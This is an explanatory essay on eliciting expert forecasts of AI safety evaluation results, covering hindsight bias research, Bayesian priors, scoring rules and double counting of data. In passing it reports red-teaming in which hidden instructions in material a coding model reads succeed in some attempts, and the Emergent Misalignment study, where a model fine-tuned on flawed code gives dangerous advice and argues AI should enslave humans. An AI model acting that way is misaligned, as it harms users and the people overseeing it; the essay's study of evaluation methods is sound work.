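# Eliciting expert forecasts before or after AI safety evaluation results are seen

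## What it means to state a belief before or after a result

Expert elicitation means asking experts, by a set procedure, to state their beliefs as probabilities. Nuclear safety engineers rely on it, and AI risk modelers have adopted it because there are few or no statistics on the events that worry them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the report of a technical workshop, describes it as a formal way to gather and combine expert judgements and to quantify uncertainty. One use is to ask experts what they expect a safety test of an AI model to show. They can answer before or after seeing the results, and people disagree about whether an answer given afterwards is useful.

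In a hypothetical case, a company hires a red team, people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave or get past its safeguards. The team succeeds in 7% of its attempts. The company shows this figure to a panel of security specialists and then asks how often they had expected such models to fail. The median answer is 8%, and the company announces that the result was in line with expert expectations.

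A critic will object that the panel simply repeated the result it had been shown. Suppose that, if the team had succeeded in 40% of its attempts, the same panel would have remembered expecting about 35%. Its answer would then depend only on the result, so anyone who already knew the result would learn nothing more about the model from the answer, and the panel could never have reported being surprised. It is harder to dismiss the milder objection that the specialists did hold a view beforehand, but their answer blends that view with the 7% in proportions nobody outside can work out. How strongly people blend the two is an empirical question, which psychologists study under the name of hindsight bias, the tendency to judge a known outcome as having been more predictable than it was.

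Most published versions of this complaint come from social science. Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms* describes how the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld tricked his readers in 1949. He listed findings from wartime research on American soldiers, including that men from the countryside were in better spirits than men from cities, and gave an easy explanation for each. Then he revealed that the researchers had found the opposite. His point was that readers would have called the true findings obvious too. The article also quotes the economists Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt, who argue that once the results are out, hindsight makes it hard for researchers to say honestly what they had expected. For this reason, *Forecasting the Results of Experiments* (DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt, 2020) says that predictions should always be collected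 in advance.

### What an evaluation produces, and who sees it first

Developers test frontier models (those among the most capable of their time) before release, and the results take several forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, has examples of most of them. The simplest is a benchmark score. Mythos 5.1, for example, scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions with images, on which human experts had averaged 0.221.

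Red-teaming measures how often attacks succeed. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI models, tested Fable 5.1 with an automated attacker in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts in each. The attacker hid instructions in material the model would read while working. Without the extra probes that Anthropic uses to detect such instructions, 9.26% of the attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 31 of the 40 scenarios.

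Some evaluation results are opinions. Anthropic asked specialists who had worked with Mythos 5.1 to rate its help on a scale from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. The specialists formed these opinions by using the model, so their ratings are part of the evaluation's result and cannot also serve as a record of what anyone expected that result to be.

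An uplift trial is an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without AI help. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, set 153 novices to laboratory work for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. As Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report, 5.2% of those with access to language models completed all three core tasks, against 6.6% of those with the internet alone, a gap that chance could easily produce. Each percentage is a dangerous-capability rate, the share of attempts at a hazardous task that a model, or a person with its help, completes. (The internet-only figure is the baseline for comparison.)

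Developers see most of these numbers first. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house, and the outside testers shared their results with the company. OpenAI likewise describes internal and external testing of GPT-6 Astra for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Outside testers can also see results early. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio worked with several checkpoints of that OpenAI model before launch and found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts.

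On the day before a release, dozens of people may know a result that is hidden from everyone else. An outside specialist can still give an honest forecast of it, but the engineer who ran the test already knows the result. Anthropic also tests multiple snapshots of a model during training, so its staff may have seen earlier scores long before anyone runs the final test.

### Failure probability, prior and posterior

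A *failure probability* is the chance that a model or its safeguards behave in an unwanted way on one attempt or conversation of a stated kind. The probability depends on the kind. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines it for an "operational profile", the mix of tasks that a model will handle in practice. Each task ends in success or failure, and the failure probability is the chance that the model fails the next task from that mix.

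The failure rate depends on the mix of tasks and attackers. In coding work, Fable 5.1 failed on 9.26% of attempts by Gray Swan's older attacker and on 56.87% of attempts by a stronger attacker in the same 40 scenarios. In tasks where the model operates a computer through its screen, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded, or 0.07%. The coding figures describe the whole system more than Fable 5.1 itself, because a safety filter passed most requests in those tests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. An expert asked how likely the model is to fail therefore needs to know which task and which attacker the question is about.

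Nobody knows a failure probability exactly, so a careful expert gives a range of values and weights some more heavily than others. This is a *prior distribution* if the expert states it without using the data about to be analysed. Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Prior knowledge elicitation*, define a prior by the information available "prior to considering the current data at hand". An expert may therefore have read every earlier system card and still hold a prior about the next model, as long as she hasn't seen that model's results.

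The *posterior distribution* is the prior updated on the data using Bayes' rule. The rule multiplies the prior weight of each possible failure probability by the chance of seeing the data if that value were correct, then rescales the products so that they add up to one.

The less data there will be, the more the prior matters. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (Falconer, Frank and colleagues, 2022) describes a company that wants to know whether its new security system will fail. The company has no record of breaches, and the single observation from a first breach would hardly change the prior. The company would probably also change the system after a breach, so the old prior would describe a system that no longer exists. Developers who patch a safeguard after each successful attack are in much the same position.

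### Grading a forecast

Forecasts are more use if somebody can grade them. A *proper scoring rule* is a way of grading under which a forecaster's best expected score comes from stating what she believes. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Lower is better. If a forecaster gives 30% to the event "the red team succeeds in more than a tenth of its attempts", and it does, her score is

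(0.30 − 1)² = 0.49.

If the event had not happened, she would have scored 0.09. If she believes 30%, her expected score for saying so is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. If she said 10% or 50% instead, it would be 0.25, so moving her answer in either direction worsens her expected score.

The Brier score measures the accuracy of a single probability. Parry and colleagues instead asked for quantiles, the points that divide a forecaster's range of possible values into stated shares of probability. They used a related rule, the s-score, which gives better scores to forecasts that are both accurate and informative. Either score is meaningful only if the forecaster did not know the outcome, since anyone who does can get a perfect Brier score by assigning it a probability of 100%. The outcome must also eventually become known, which is a limitation here. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* lists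 calibration against ground truth, which means checking stated probabilities against what happens, among the unresolved challenges.

### When people give their forecasts

*Prospective elicitation* finishes before the result exists, as when a panel writes down its expectations before the red team starts work. In *outcome-blinded elicitation*, the result, or the data behind it, may already exist, but the respondents have not seen it. In *retrospective elicitation*, the respondents already know the result.

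DellaVigna and Vivalt, in *Forecasting Social Science*, count 53,298 forecasts for 100 projects on the Social Science Prediction Platform between 2020 and 2024. The platform's *Forecasting Survey Guide* allows forecasts from when a study has a design but no data until all the data are in but nobody has examined the results. The earliest of these forecasts are prospective and the latest are outcome-blinded.

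AI evaluations don't quite fit the scheme, because someone at the company has usually seen the results before an outside panel meets, and that person may also write the questions. The guide warns that forecasts collected after results are known may focus on "unusual" results, such as very large effects, unless the researchers specified the outcomes in advance. This can happen even if the panel hasn't seen the results, because a developer who has seen twenty scores can choose to ask about the one the panel is likely to predict badly or the one that makes the model look safest.

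Recording a forecast before the result also gives a researcher proof that memory alone can't provide. BITSS's *Emerging benefits and insights from a year of forecasting* points out that the platform keeps a time-stamped record of when forecasts came in, which a researcher can show to skeptics.

The forecasts of the Active Site trial are best classed as outcome-blinded. The trial ran from June to August 2025, and Active Site first approached the forecasters' organisers in August. The respondents answered before the results were in, but much of the laboratory work they were predicting had probably taken place by then. This timing still keeps hindsight out of the forecasts, provided nothing leaked. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again knowing the outcome, which made the second round retrospective.

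Retrospective elicitation can be used to ask two different questions: "What did you expect?", as in the made-up case above, and "What do you believe now?" The result is supposed to affect the answer to the second. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) deals with this second question. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and the paper discusses asking experts how probable a claim in the argument is, given the evidence for it. One such claim is that a model did not score above a stated baseline on a set of cybersecurity tasks. The experts' answer is a posterior, and nobody is misled as long as everyone treats it as one. But an analyst who relabels it as a prior and updates it on the same result counts the data twice.

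The same paper also contains a different kind of claim, that the developer would take the system offline within a day if the safety case failed. To judge it, an expert has to forecast how executives would behave in an event that has not happened. A single session can therefore be retrospective for one question and prospective for the next. Which term applies depends on both the question and the result, so the date of the session is not enough to determine it.

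### Fixing the update in advance

A forecast of a result does not show how the forecaster will interpret it. A forecaster who sees an alarming score can always decide that the test was poor. A *conditional forecast* is a probability, stated in advance, for what the forecaster will believe or what will happen if a given result occurs. It removes much of the freedom to reinterpret the result afterward.

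In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when they were asked to assume that AI matched the best team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test. The experts had in effect said beforehand that such a result should raise their estimate about fivefold. The institute and SecureBio later found that OpenAI's o3 already matched a top team, so any new forecasts from the experts could be compared with the 1.5% they had given earlier.

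Numbers like these also constrain each other. Someone who gave a probability of 0.3% overall and 1.5% if the condition holds could not consistently think the condition more than 20% likely, because 0.2 × 1.5% is already 0.3%. This limit need not hold for group medians, because the two medians may come from different people. An interviewer can check for this and ask an inconsistent respondent to reconsider her figures while the result is still unknown.

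*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) extends the idea to a table in which experts give a value for each step of a harmful scenario at each of several levels of AI capability. When a new model's score arrives, the analyst can read the risk from the table without consulting the experts again. Someone still has to choose which conditions are worth including. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate predictions) and collected 75 questions whose answers would significantly change the interviewees' views on AI risk.

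Conditional forecasts cover only the results that somebody thought to list. A forecaster may depart from her stated figure if she learns something outside the condition, such as that the test questions had leaked into the model's training data, but she has to explain why.

### The example: 200 attempts

The rest of the discussion uses one example. A red team has planned but not started 200 independent attempts to get past a model's safeguards and obtain an answer that the safeguards should block. Each successful attempt counts as a failure of the model. The true probability of failure, θ, is unknown and is the same on every attempt.

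The figure of 200 attempts is realistic, since Gray Swan's attacker made that many at each scenario. The assumption that attempts are independent is less realistic. If every Gray Swan attempt against Fable 5.1 had independently had the same 9.26% chance of success, the chance of a scenario surviving all 200 would have been about four in a billion. Nine of the 40 scenarios did survive, so some are evidently much harder to attack than others. The example is therefore closer to a single scenario than to a whole test suite.

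To state a prior for θ, an expert needs a curve over all the values from 0 to 100%. The usual choice is the *beta distribution*, whose shape depends only on two positive numbers, a and b. The expert's belief is about as strong as if she had already watched a + b attempts and seen the model fail in a of them. Her average guess for θ is a/(a + b), and the curve narrows as a + b grows. The height of the curve at θ is proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1). When a = b = 1, the curve is flat and every failure rate gets the same weight.

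The attempts in this reading are imaginary and represent how much the expert thinks she knows. An expert who chooses a = 1 and b = 19 has an average guess of 1/20, or 5%. She puts 90% of her belief between 0.3% and 14.6%, and allows a chance of roughly one in seven that the model fails on more than a tenth of attempts. A colleague who chooses a = 10 and b = 190 has the same average guess, but puts 90% of his belief between roughly 3% and 8%. If the panel's organiser asked each for a single best estimate of the failure rate, both might say 5%, and the organiser would never learn that a rate of 12% would astonish the colleague but not the first expert.

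## How knowing a result changes what experts say they expected

Research on hindsight bias grew out of experiments about little-known events. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), Fischhoff gave students at two Israeli universities a passage of about 150 words on, for example, the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He asked them to judge from the passage how probable each of four possible outcomes was. One group got only the passage. Four other groups also got a final sentence stating that one of the outcomes had occurred, with a different outcome for each group, so three of the four sentences were false. In one run, with 20 students per group, the average answers were as follows.

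| Outcome | Students who knew no outcome | Students who believed this was the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Students also gave higher estimates for false outcomes when told those had occurred, so they can't simply have been recalling that the British won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons over four events, and the estimate rose in all of them, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Hearing that an outcome had occurred roughly doubled the odds people gave it, and the multiplier tended to be larger for outcomes that had looked unlikely.

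Some of that rise could be reasonable because, as Fischhoff concedes, a judge who has seen several such wars ought to learn something from how the next one ends. So he gave another 80 students the passages and the outcomes and told them to "answer as you would have had you not known what happened". The company in the made-up case asked its panel to do essentially the same thing after showing it the 7% result. The students' estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average, and the small drop from 10.8 could be due to chance. He then asked 94 more students to guess how people who did not know the outcome had answered. Those who knew an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who did not.

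The 80 students' answers also suggest that the critic's claim that a retrospective answer depends only on the result is too strong. For one of the events, a patient's course in therapy, uninformed students gave one outcome a probability of 6.3% and another 39.4%. Students who were trying to ignore what they knew gave the first outcome 19.6% when they believed it had happened, and the second 57.3% when they believed that one had, so their answers still reflected how plausible each outcome had looked beforehand. But nobody could have worked backward from those answers to the original views. Across 16 comparisons, the shift ranged from a fall of about 3 percentage points to a rise of about 18, so an analyst can't subtract a standard correction.

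Knowing the outcome changed people's reasons as well as their estimates. The passage on the Gurkha war mentions that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students rated the importance of this detail on a seven-point scale. Those who believed the British had won gave it 5.78, compared with 4.28 from those who knew no outcome and 4.11 from those who believed the Gurkhas had won. Similarly, a security specialist who learns that a red team got through by using very long conversations may feel that these had always been the obvious weakness. If asked to justify the forecast she remembers making, she would then give a convincing answer, but it would not be evidence that she held that view before she knew the result.

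### Judging the results of experiments

Hindsight bias also appears in judgments of scientific experiments, which resemble safety evaluations more than wars do. In *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) described the designs of several experiments to participants, then showed some of them the results and asked the others to treat the same results as hypothetical. *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) summarises the findings: people who had seen the real results found them less surprising and thought them more likely to replicate.

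Slovic and Fischhoff worried that members of the public who find a scientific result obvious may decide the study was unnecessary. People could judge a safety test the same way. In *The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information* (1976), Fischhoff warns that decision makers who undervalue the information they receive may stop gathering more. A manager who feels she already knew what the red team would find has less reason to pay for another exercise.

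An explanation printed beside a result can add to hindsight bias. Munnich and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment in which Wong gave people the outcomes of 12 studies of teaching methods, some real and some the opposite of the real ones. Participants rated an outcome as more obvious when it came with an explanation. Developers who publish a score often add a paragraph on why the model behaved as it did, so a panel that reads the whole document sees both the result and an explanation.

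### How large the effect is

The average effect is modest. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations between judgements made with and without knowledge of the outcome. If answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who knows the outcome will give a higher estimate than a randomly chosen person who doesn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

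In an earlier analysis of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias*, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) reported a correlation of 0.17 and called it small. Converted to the same scale as the later analysis, that is about 0.35 standard deviations, so the two nearly agree on the size of the effect and differ mainly in tone. They also estimated how many people would make a different decision because of the bias. The estimates ranged from nobody to somewhere between 7% and 27%, depending on how familiar the task was and what people learned about the outcome.

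Neither average applies directly to an AI safety panel. Both analyses found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, than for other material. Twelve of the 95 studies in Guilbault's analysis were unpublished, but if researchers left many more null results unpublished, the true average is lower.

Attempts to repeat the original work have had mixed results. In the atlas of replications kept by FORRT, a research-training organisation, the page on *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists one success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, with 608 participants and an average effect of 0.40. According to FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, the same project also repeated Fischhoff's test of whether people can ignore an outcome, and found an effect of 0.60 with 890 participants. The atlas also lists two failures, by Pinto in 2024 and by Seda and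 colleagues in 2025. These failures are a reason to doubt that the bias will appear with every group and every question, but they are weak evidence that it doesn't exist, given how many other studies have found it.

### Misremembering, inevitability and foreseeability

People who say "I expected that" may be misremembering their own forecast ("I said it would happen"), seeing the outcome as inevitable ("It had to happen"), or believing that they could have foreseen it ("I knew it would happen"). Roese and Vohs (2012) distinguish these three mistakes in *Hindsight Bias*, but add that they overlap and that the evidence for separating them is sparse. The distinction is still useful here because a written forecast affects them very differently.

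The clearest evidence that people misremember their forecasts comes from a study of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Before the trips, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked them to recall their answers (*I Knew It Would Happen*, 1974). People remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they thought had happened, and lower ones to events they thought had not.

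The distortion can be slight over short periods. In his 1976 report, Fischhoff had 40 people answer general-knowledge questions, showed them the correct answers and immediately asked them to recall their own. They had given the correct answers an average probability of 0.619, and they remembered it as 0.645. Another 40 people saw each question with its answer and had to say how they would have responded without it. This group overestimated itself far more clearly. On 19 of 25 questions, it claimed higher probabilities than uninformed people had given. An expert who never made a forecast is like the second group because she has no forecast to remember and must invent a past opinion.

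Writing a forecast down prevents experts from misremembering it, but doesn't stop the result from seeming inevitable afterward. Roese and Vohs note that even a surprising outcome can come to seem inevitable once people have explained it. Suppose an expert writes that a red team will succeed in 5% of its attempts, and it succeeds in 40%. She can't claim she wrote 40%, but she may decide that a model trained the way this one was had been bound to fail, and that her 5% was a slip. She would then learn less than she should about how unreliable her forecasts are.

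Foreseeability is an expert's belief that she could have predicted the result. A forecast written beforehand doesn't stop her from feeling that she knew, but it lets other people check whether she did. A commentator who recorded no forecast can claim foresight without risk of contradiction.

Motives probably affect what people say they expected. Experiments have given mixed results on whether people show more or less hindsight bias after a bad outcome. One explanation that Roese and Vohs discuss is that people who felt in control excuse themselves by saying they could never have seen it coming, while bystanders flatter themselves by saying they knew it would happen. If that is right, the developer of a safeguard that fails will tend to call the failure unforeseeable, and outside critics will tend to call it obvious. An interviewer who asks both groups after the failure would then mistake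 the effect of their roles for a difference in what they had expected.

People can also misremember when they formed a belief. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment by Fessel, Epstude and Roese in which participants gave repeated estimates while watching events unfold, then tried to reconstruct those estimates once they knew the outcome. They accurately recalled the pattern of their growing confidence but placed it too early. An engineer who watches scores arrive from successive snapshots of a model could easily make the same mistake, sincerely reporting that she expected a result before training when she only came to expect it halfway through.

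### Whether experts do better

Most of these experiments used students, and the evidence on whether experts are less prone to hindsight bias is mixed. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found that familiarity with the task changed the size of the bias. Roese and Vohs interpret that analysis as showing less bias among experts, but they report that Guilbault's later analysis, which defined expertise more strictly, found no relation between expertise and bias.

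Two sets of experiments about baseball found opposite effects of expertise on hindsight bias. In the one that Roese and Vohs find most convincing, expert and novice players swung real bats at a simulated ball, predicted where it would land, saw where it landed and then recalled their prediction. The experts' memories shifted less toward the true landing place than the novices' did. *The Effects of Expertise on the Hindsight Bias* (2016) describes a different task, in which people read an essay about baseball and then tried to answer questions as if they had never read it. The more they knew about baseball, the worse they did. In a further experiment on other topics, the bias was again greater the higher people ranked their own expertise. Persuading people that they were experts did not increase the bias, which suggests that it comes with real knowledge and the feeling of knowing that accompanies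 it.

The two results may be compatible, because the batters had to recall a prediction they had made, while the readers had to imagine not knowing the outcome. Roese and Vohs had already suggested that expertise might reduce misremembering but increase the sense that one could have foreseen the outcome. When a company shows specialists an AI safety result and asks what they would have expected, the specialists' task is closer to that of the readers, and expertise seems to make people worse at it.

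Feedback probably matters more than credentials. Roese and Vohs argue that experts such as weather forecasters and chess players can correct their judgements because they quickly learn whether they were right, while political experts and clinical psychologists get sparser and more ambiguous feedback. People who evaluate AI models see many scores, but a score is feedback on a prediction only if someone made the prediction first. Specialists who never record a forecast may therefore work for years without learning how accurate their expectations are.

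### Warnings and considering the opposite

Telling people about hindsight bias does very little to reduce it. In experiments reported in 1976, which involved about 320 people in all, Fischhoff urged some participants to think harder and told others what the bias was and how they might avoid it. Neither had any appreciable effect. His retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reaches the same conclusion about warnings and says only that helping people to reconstruct their past perspective "might help". A questionnaire instruction asking experts to disregard the result is therefore not a safeguard against the bias.

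Making people explain how things could have turned out otherwise works better. When Slovic and Fischhoff had participants consider how an experiment might have produced different results, the bias shrank but did not disappear. Roese and Vohs, who call this strategy "consider the opposite", describe a similar result with clinicians who read about a patient's symptoms, learned the correct diagnosis and estimated how likely they would have thought it. Those who first had to give a reason for each of the competing diagnoses showed less bias, though still some.

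Asking people to imagine alternative outcomes can also backfire. Munnich and colleagues describe an experiment, again using the Gurkha war, in which people rated an alternative outcome as more likely after producing two thoughts about it, but less likely after producing ten. They apparently took the difficulty of finding ten as a sign that the alternative was far-fetched. Roese and Vohs recommend two or three at most. They also warn that an alternative built on one prominent cause can strengthen hindsight bias. Someone who thinks "if the developer had filtered the training data, the model would have refused" has also found a neat explanation for the real outcome.

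It is uncertain how much the remedy reduces hindsight bias overall. Roese and Vohs call it consistently effective, but Guilbault and colleagues found that studies which tried to reduce the bias did not have smaller effects than other studies. Both can be true, because that comparison pools every kind of attempt, and ineffective warnings could hide a benefit from better methods. Munnich and colleagues had 112 online workers and 166 psychology students explain an alternative result for each of four studies, and afterwards found little hindsight bias. They suspect that the explaining removed it, but every participant did the explaining, so there was no comparison group to show whether they would have been biased without it.

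Asking a panel that has already seen a result for two or three ways it could have come out differently takes little effort and is probably worth doing. This reduces hindsight bias by an unknown amount, but the panel's answers still can't replace a forecast. Fischhoff suggests a simpler question for private use, "Had I been told the opposite would I have believed it?", but admits that he had no evidence it works.

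### The emergent misalignment survey

AI safety has a small example of this. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. In conversations unrelated to programming, the trained model then gave dangerous advice and argued that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about a fifth of the time on a selected set of questions.

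Before publishing, the team gave researchers a long list of possible results and asked them to rate how surprising each would be. The list mixed the real results with invented ones. According to Owain Evans, the paper's senior author, the researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. After the paper came out, many commentators said they had expected the results.

The result might seem obvious afterward, but the opposite result would have been just as easy to explain. A model that learns to slip flaws into people's code has perhaps learned to act like somebody who wishes them harm, and such a character would give bad advice on other subjects too. If the opposite had happened, experts could have said that training on code changes only how a model writes code. Lazarsfeld's readers could likewise have explained the opposite findings about the soldiers.

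The survey was small and informal, and it can't show how much of the later reaction was hindsight. It recorded ratings of surprise instead of probabilities, so nobody can score the answers. More importantly, the survey respondents and the later commentators were different people. Some commentators may really have expected the result, and those who did had the most reason to speak up. Slovic and Fischhoff could compare people who saw a result with similar people who did not. Evans and his co-authors surveyed only people who had not seen the result, and the later reactions came from whoever chose to comment in public.

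The list is still worth copying, because mixing real and invented results hides which ones are real. If the team had asked only about the real result, respondents could have guessed the answer from the question, since few people would ask whether training on insecure code makes a model praise the enslavement of humanity unless something like it had happened. The list also took little effort to add, and without it the team could have offered no evidence beyond their own claim that the finding was unexpected.

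### Anchoring on one's own forecast

Stating a belief before seeing the evidence may also change how well people interpret it. In *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery*, Koonchanok and colleagues (2023) showed people scatterplots and asked them to infer the relationship that had produced the data. Some plots reflected a true relationship, while others showed a pattern that arose by chance. Participants who stated their beliefs before seeing the plots inferred the true relationship about 21% more often than those who did not, and made about 12% fewer false discoveries.

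This benefit is separate from the protection against hindsight, because the measure was what people concluded from the data rather than what they remembered expecting. Stating a belief first probably helps because people can then compare the chart with it, which makes them less likely to be persuaded by a chance pattern. A reader of a long evaluation report faces a similar task when one score out of forty looks alarming. But scatterplots are much simpler than safety evaluations, and even with scatterplots the improvement was moderate.

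Koonchanok and colleagues also found a sign that stating a belief may anchor people to it, so that they revise it too little when the evidence against it is strong. This would be the more dangerous error for AI safety. An expert who has written that a safeguard will hold has some reason to explain away a result showing that it doesn't, and more reason if her name is on the forecast.

The evidence for such anchoring is tentative, and people can cling to opinions they have never stated. A written forecast at least makes the problem visible. In the example of 200 attempts, the expert with a = 1 and b = 19 has an average guess of 5%, held about as firmly as if she had already watched 20 attempts. If the red team then succeeds 40 times, her prior implies a new average guess of (1 + 40)/(20 + 200), or about 19%. If she says 10% instead, she is either holding on to her forecast or has some reason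 to distrust the test, and the panel's organiser can ask her which. If she had given no forecast, the organiser could not tell that 10% was a strange answer for her.

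## Whether the order of belief and evidence matters in principle

Hindsight bias is a fault in human judgement, and an expert without it could in theory put a result out of her mind. But the critic's complaint about the panel that had seen the 7% figure is partly a point of logic, and it would apply to perfectly honest specialists too. Written out in steps, it goes like this:

1. Experts who have seen a result state a "prior" that depends only on that result.
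2. Such a prior would have agreed with any result, so its agreement with the real one is evidence of nothing.
3. An analyst who combines it with the result counts the same data twice.
4. Therefore, expert beliefs are useful only if the experts stated them before the result existed.

The first step is too strong, since Fischhoff's experiments suggest that most experts would mix the result with their own view. Starting with an expert who simply copies the result still makes the arithmetic simpler.

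### What agreement with the result can support

Suppose the red team in the running example succeeds in 12 of its 200 attempts. An expert with no earlier opinion reads the report and says the failure rate is about 6%. If the team had succeeded 40 times, she would have said 20%.

On one view, the report doesn't support her statement, because the statement could not have failed to fit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) quotes the philosopher Ronald Giere, who argued that facts used to build a hypothesis "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis" and so can't support it. Deborah Mayo replies with the example of someone who computes the average of a class's test scores and then hypothesizes that the class average is that number. This method would produce a hypothesis that fits whatever the scores were, but the hypothesis could not fit them if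 it were false. Colin Howson makes a similar point about an urn of black and white tickets. Someone draws many tickets, putting each one back, and then proposes that the urn has about the same share of black tickets as the draws did. The draws support this hypothesis very well, even though it was built from them.

The red team's attempts are like draws from that urn. Twelve successes would be extremely unlikely if the true rate were 1% or 20%, so they are good evidence for a rate near 6%, even though the expert copied that figure from the report. But the match between her figure and the result is no evidence that she understands the model, since she would have matched it however much or little she knew about safeguards. A copied figure therefore can't support the company's claim in the earlier case that its 7% was in line with expert expectations, because that claim was about what specialists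 had understood in advance.

### Counting 200 attempts as 400

The beta distribution makes double counting easy to see, because a and b work like tallies of the model's failures and of the attempts it withstood. An analyst who starts both tallies at zero and adds the red team's results gets a = 12 and b = 188, written Beta(12, 188). (Tallies of zero are not a proper distribution. An analyst who starts from the flat prior gets Beta(13, 189) instead, with a mean of 6.4%, and the argument is the same.) If m is the mean, the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the belief is, equals √(m(1 − m)/(a + b + 1)). For Beta(12, 188), this gives

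mean = 12/200 = 6%

standard deviation = √(0.06 × 0.94/201) ≈ 1.7 percentage points.

Now suppose the expert copies Beta(12, 188) from the report and calls it her prior. The analyst updates it on the same report, adding 12 and 188 again, and gets Beta(24, 376):

mean = 24/400 = 6%

standard deviation = √(0.06 × 0.94/401) ≈ 1.2 percentage points.

The uncertainty has shrunk by almost 30%, as if the red team had made 400 attempts, even though nobody has learned anything new. The best estimate is 6% both times, so anyone who checks only that estimate will miss the error.

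The false precision can change a decision. Suppose a developer will release the model only if there is at most a 5% chance that the failure rate exceeds 8.5%. Under Beta(12, 188) that chance is about 8%, so the developer holds the model back, but under Beta(24, 376) it is less than 3%, so the developer releases it.

### When part of the result leaks in

A more realistic expert has her own view before the test. She might expect a failure rate of 15% and believe it as firmly as if she had watched 200 attempts, which gives a prior of Beta(30, 170). If she states this prior without seeing the result, the correct update is Beta(42, 358), with a mean of 10.5%. If she has seen the result, the prior she states will probably already include some share of it. A simple model adds that share of the 12 failures and 188 non-failures to her prior counts before the analyst adds the full result.

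| Share of the result in her stated prior | Mean of her stated prior | Mean after the analyst's update | Standard deviation after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 10.5% | 1.5 points |
| A quarter | 13.2% | 10.0% | 1.4 points |
| Half | 12.0% | 9.6% | 1.3 points |
| All | 10.5% | 9.0% | 1.2 points |

The leak makes the final estimate too confident and pulls it toward the red team's figure, which here is the more reassuring one. It also hides part of the disagreement between the expert and the test. If an expert expected 15% and the red team found 6%, somebody should ask whether she or the test missed something, but the question looks less pressing if she says she expected 12%.

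An analyst who knew how much of the result had leaked into the stated prior could subtract it. Without that knowledge, the analyst can't tell what the expert originally believed. If half the result has leaked, this expert states Beta(36, 264), with a mean of 12%. Someone who had always believed 12% might state the same prior with no leak, and so might someone who had begun at 24%, less firmly, and absorbed the whole result. The shifts Fischhoff measured in his experiments varied too much to help the analyst choose between these possibilities.

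In the bottom row of the table, the expert has fully updated on the test result and states Beta(42, 358), the correct posterior under Bayes' rule. The error comes only when the analyst treats this posterior as a prior and updates it again on the same result.

### The Bayesian reply

For an ideal Bayesian, when someone wrote down a belief does not matter in itself. Bayes' rule uses only the prior and the *likelihood* (the chance of seeing the data if a given failure rate were the true one), and neither depends on when it was written down. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1921 that the "peculiar virtue of prediction or predesignation is altogether imaginary". He thought that people who valued predictions had noticed something real but misdescribed it. Someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has other grounds for it, and those grounds make the hypothesis stronger.

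A prior worked out after the results are known can be better than one recorded beforehand. Suppose an expert spends five minutes on her prior the day before the red team starts and seals it in an envelope. A week after the results come out, her colleague derives a prior solely from the attack records of ten earlier models, using a method that he writes down and anyone can repeat. If he has really left the new result out, his prior is the better informed of the two, and an analyst who insists on hers because of its date is discarding information.

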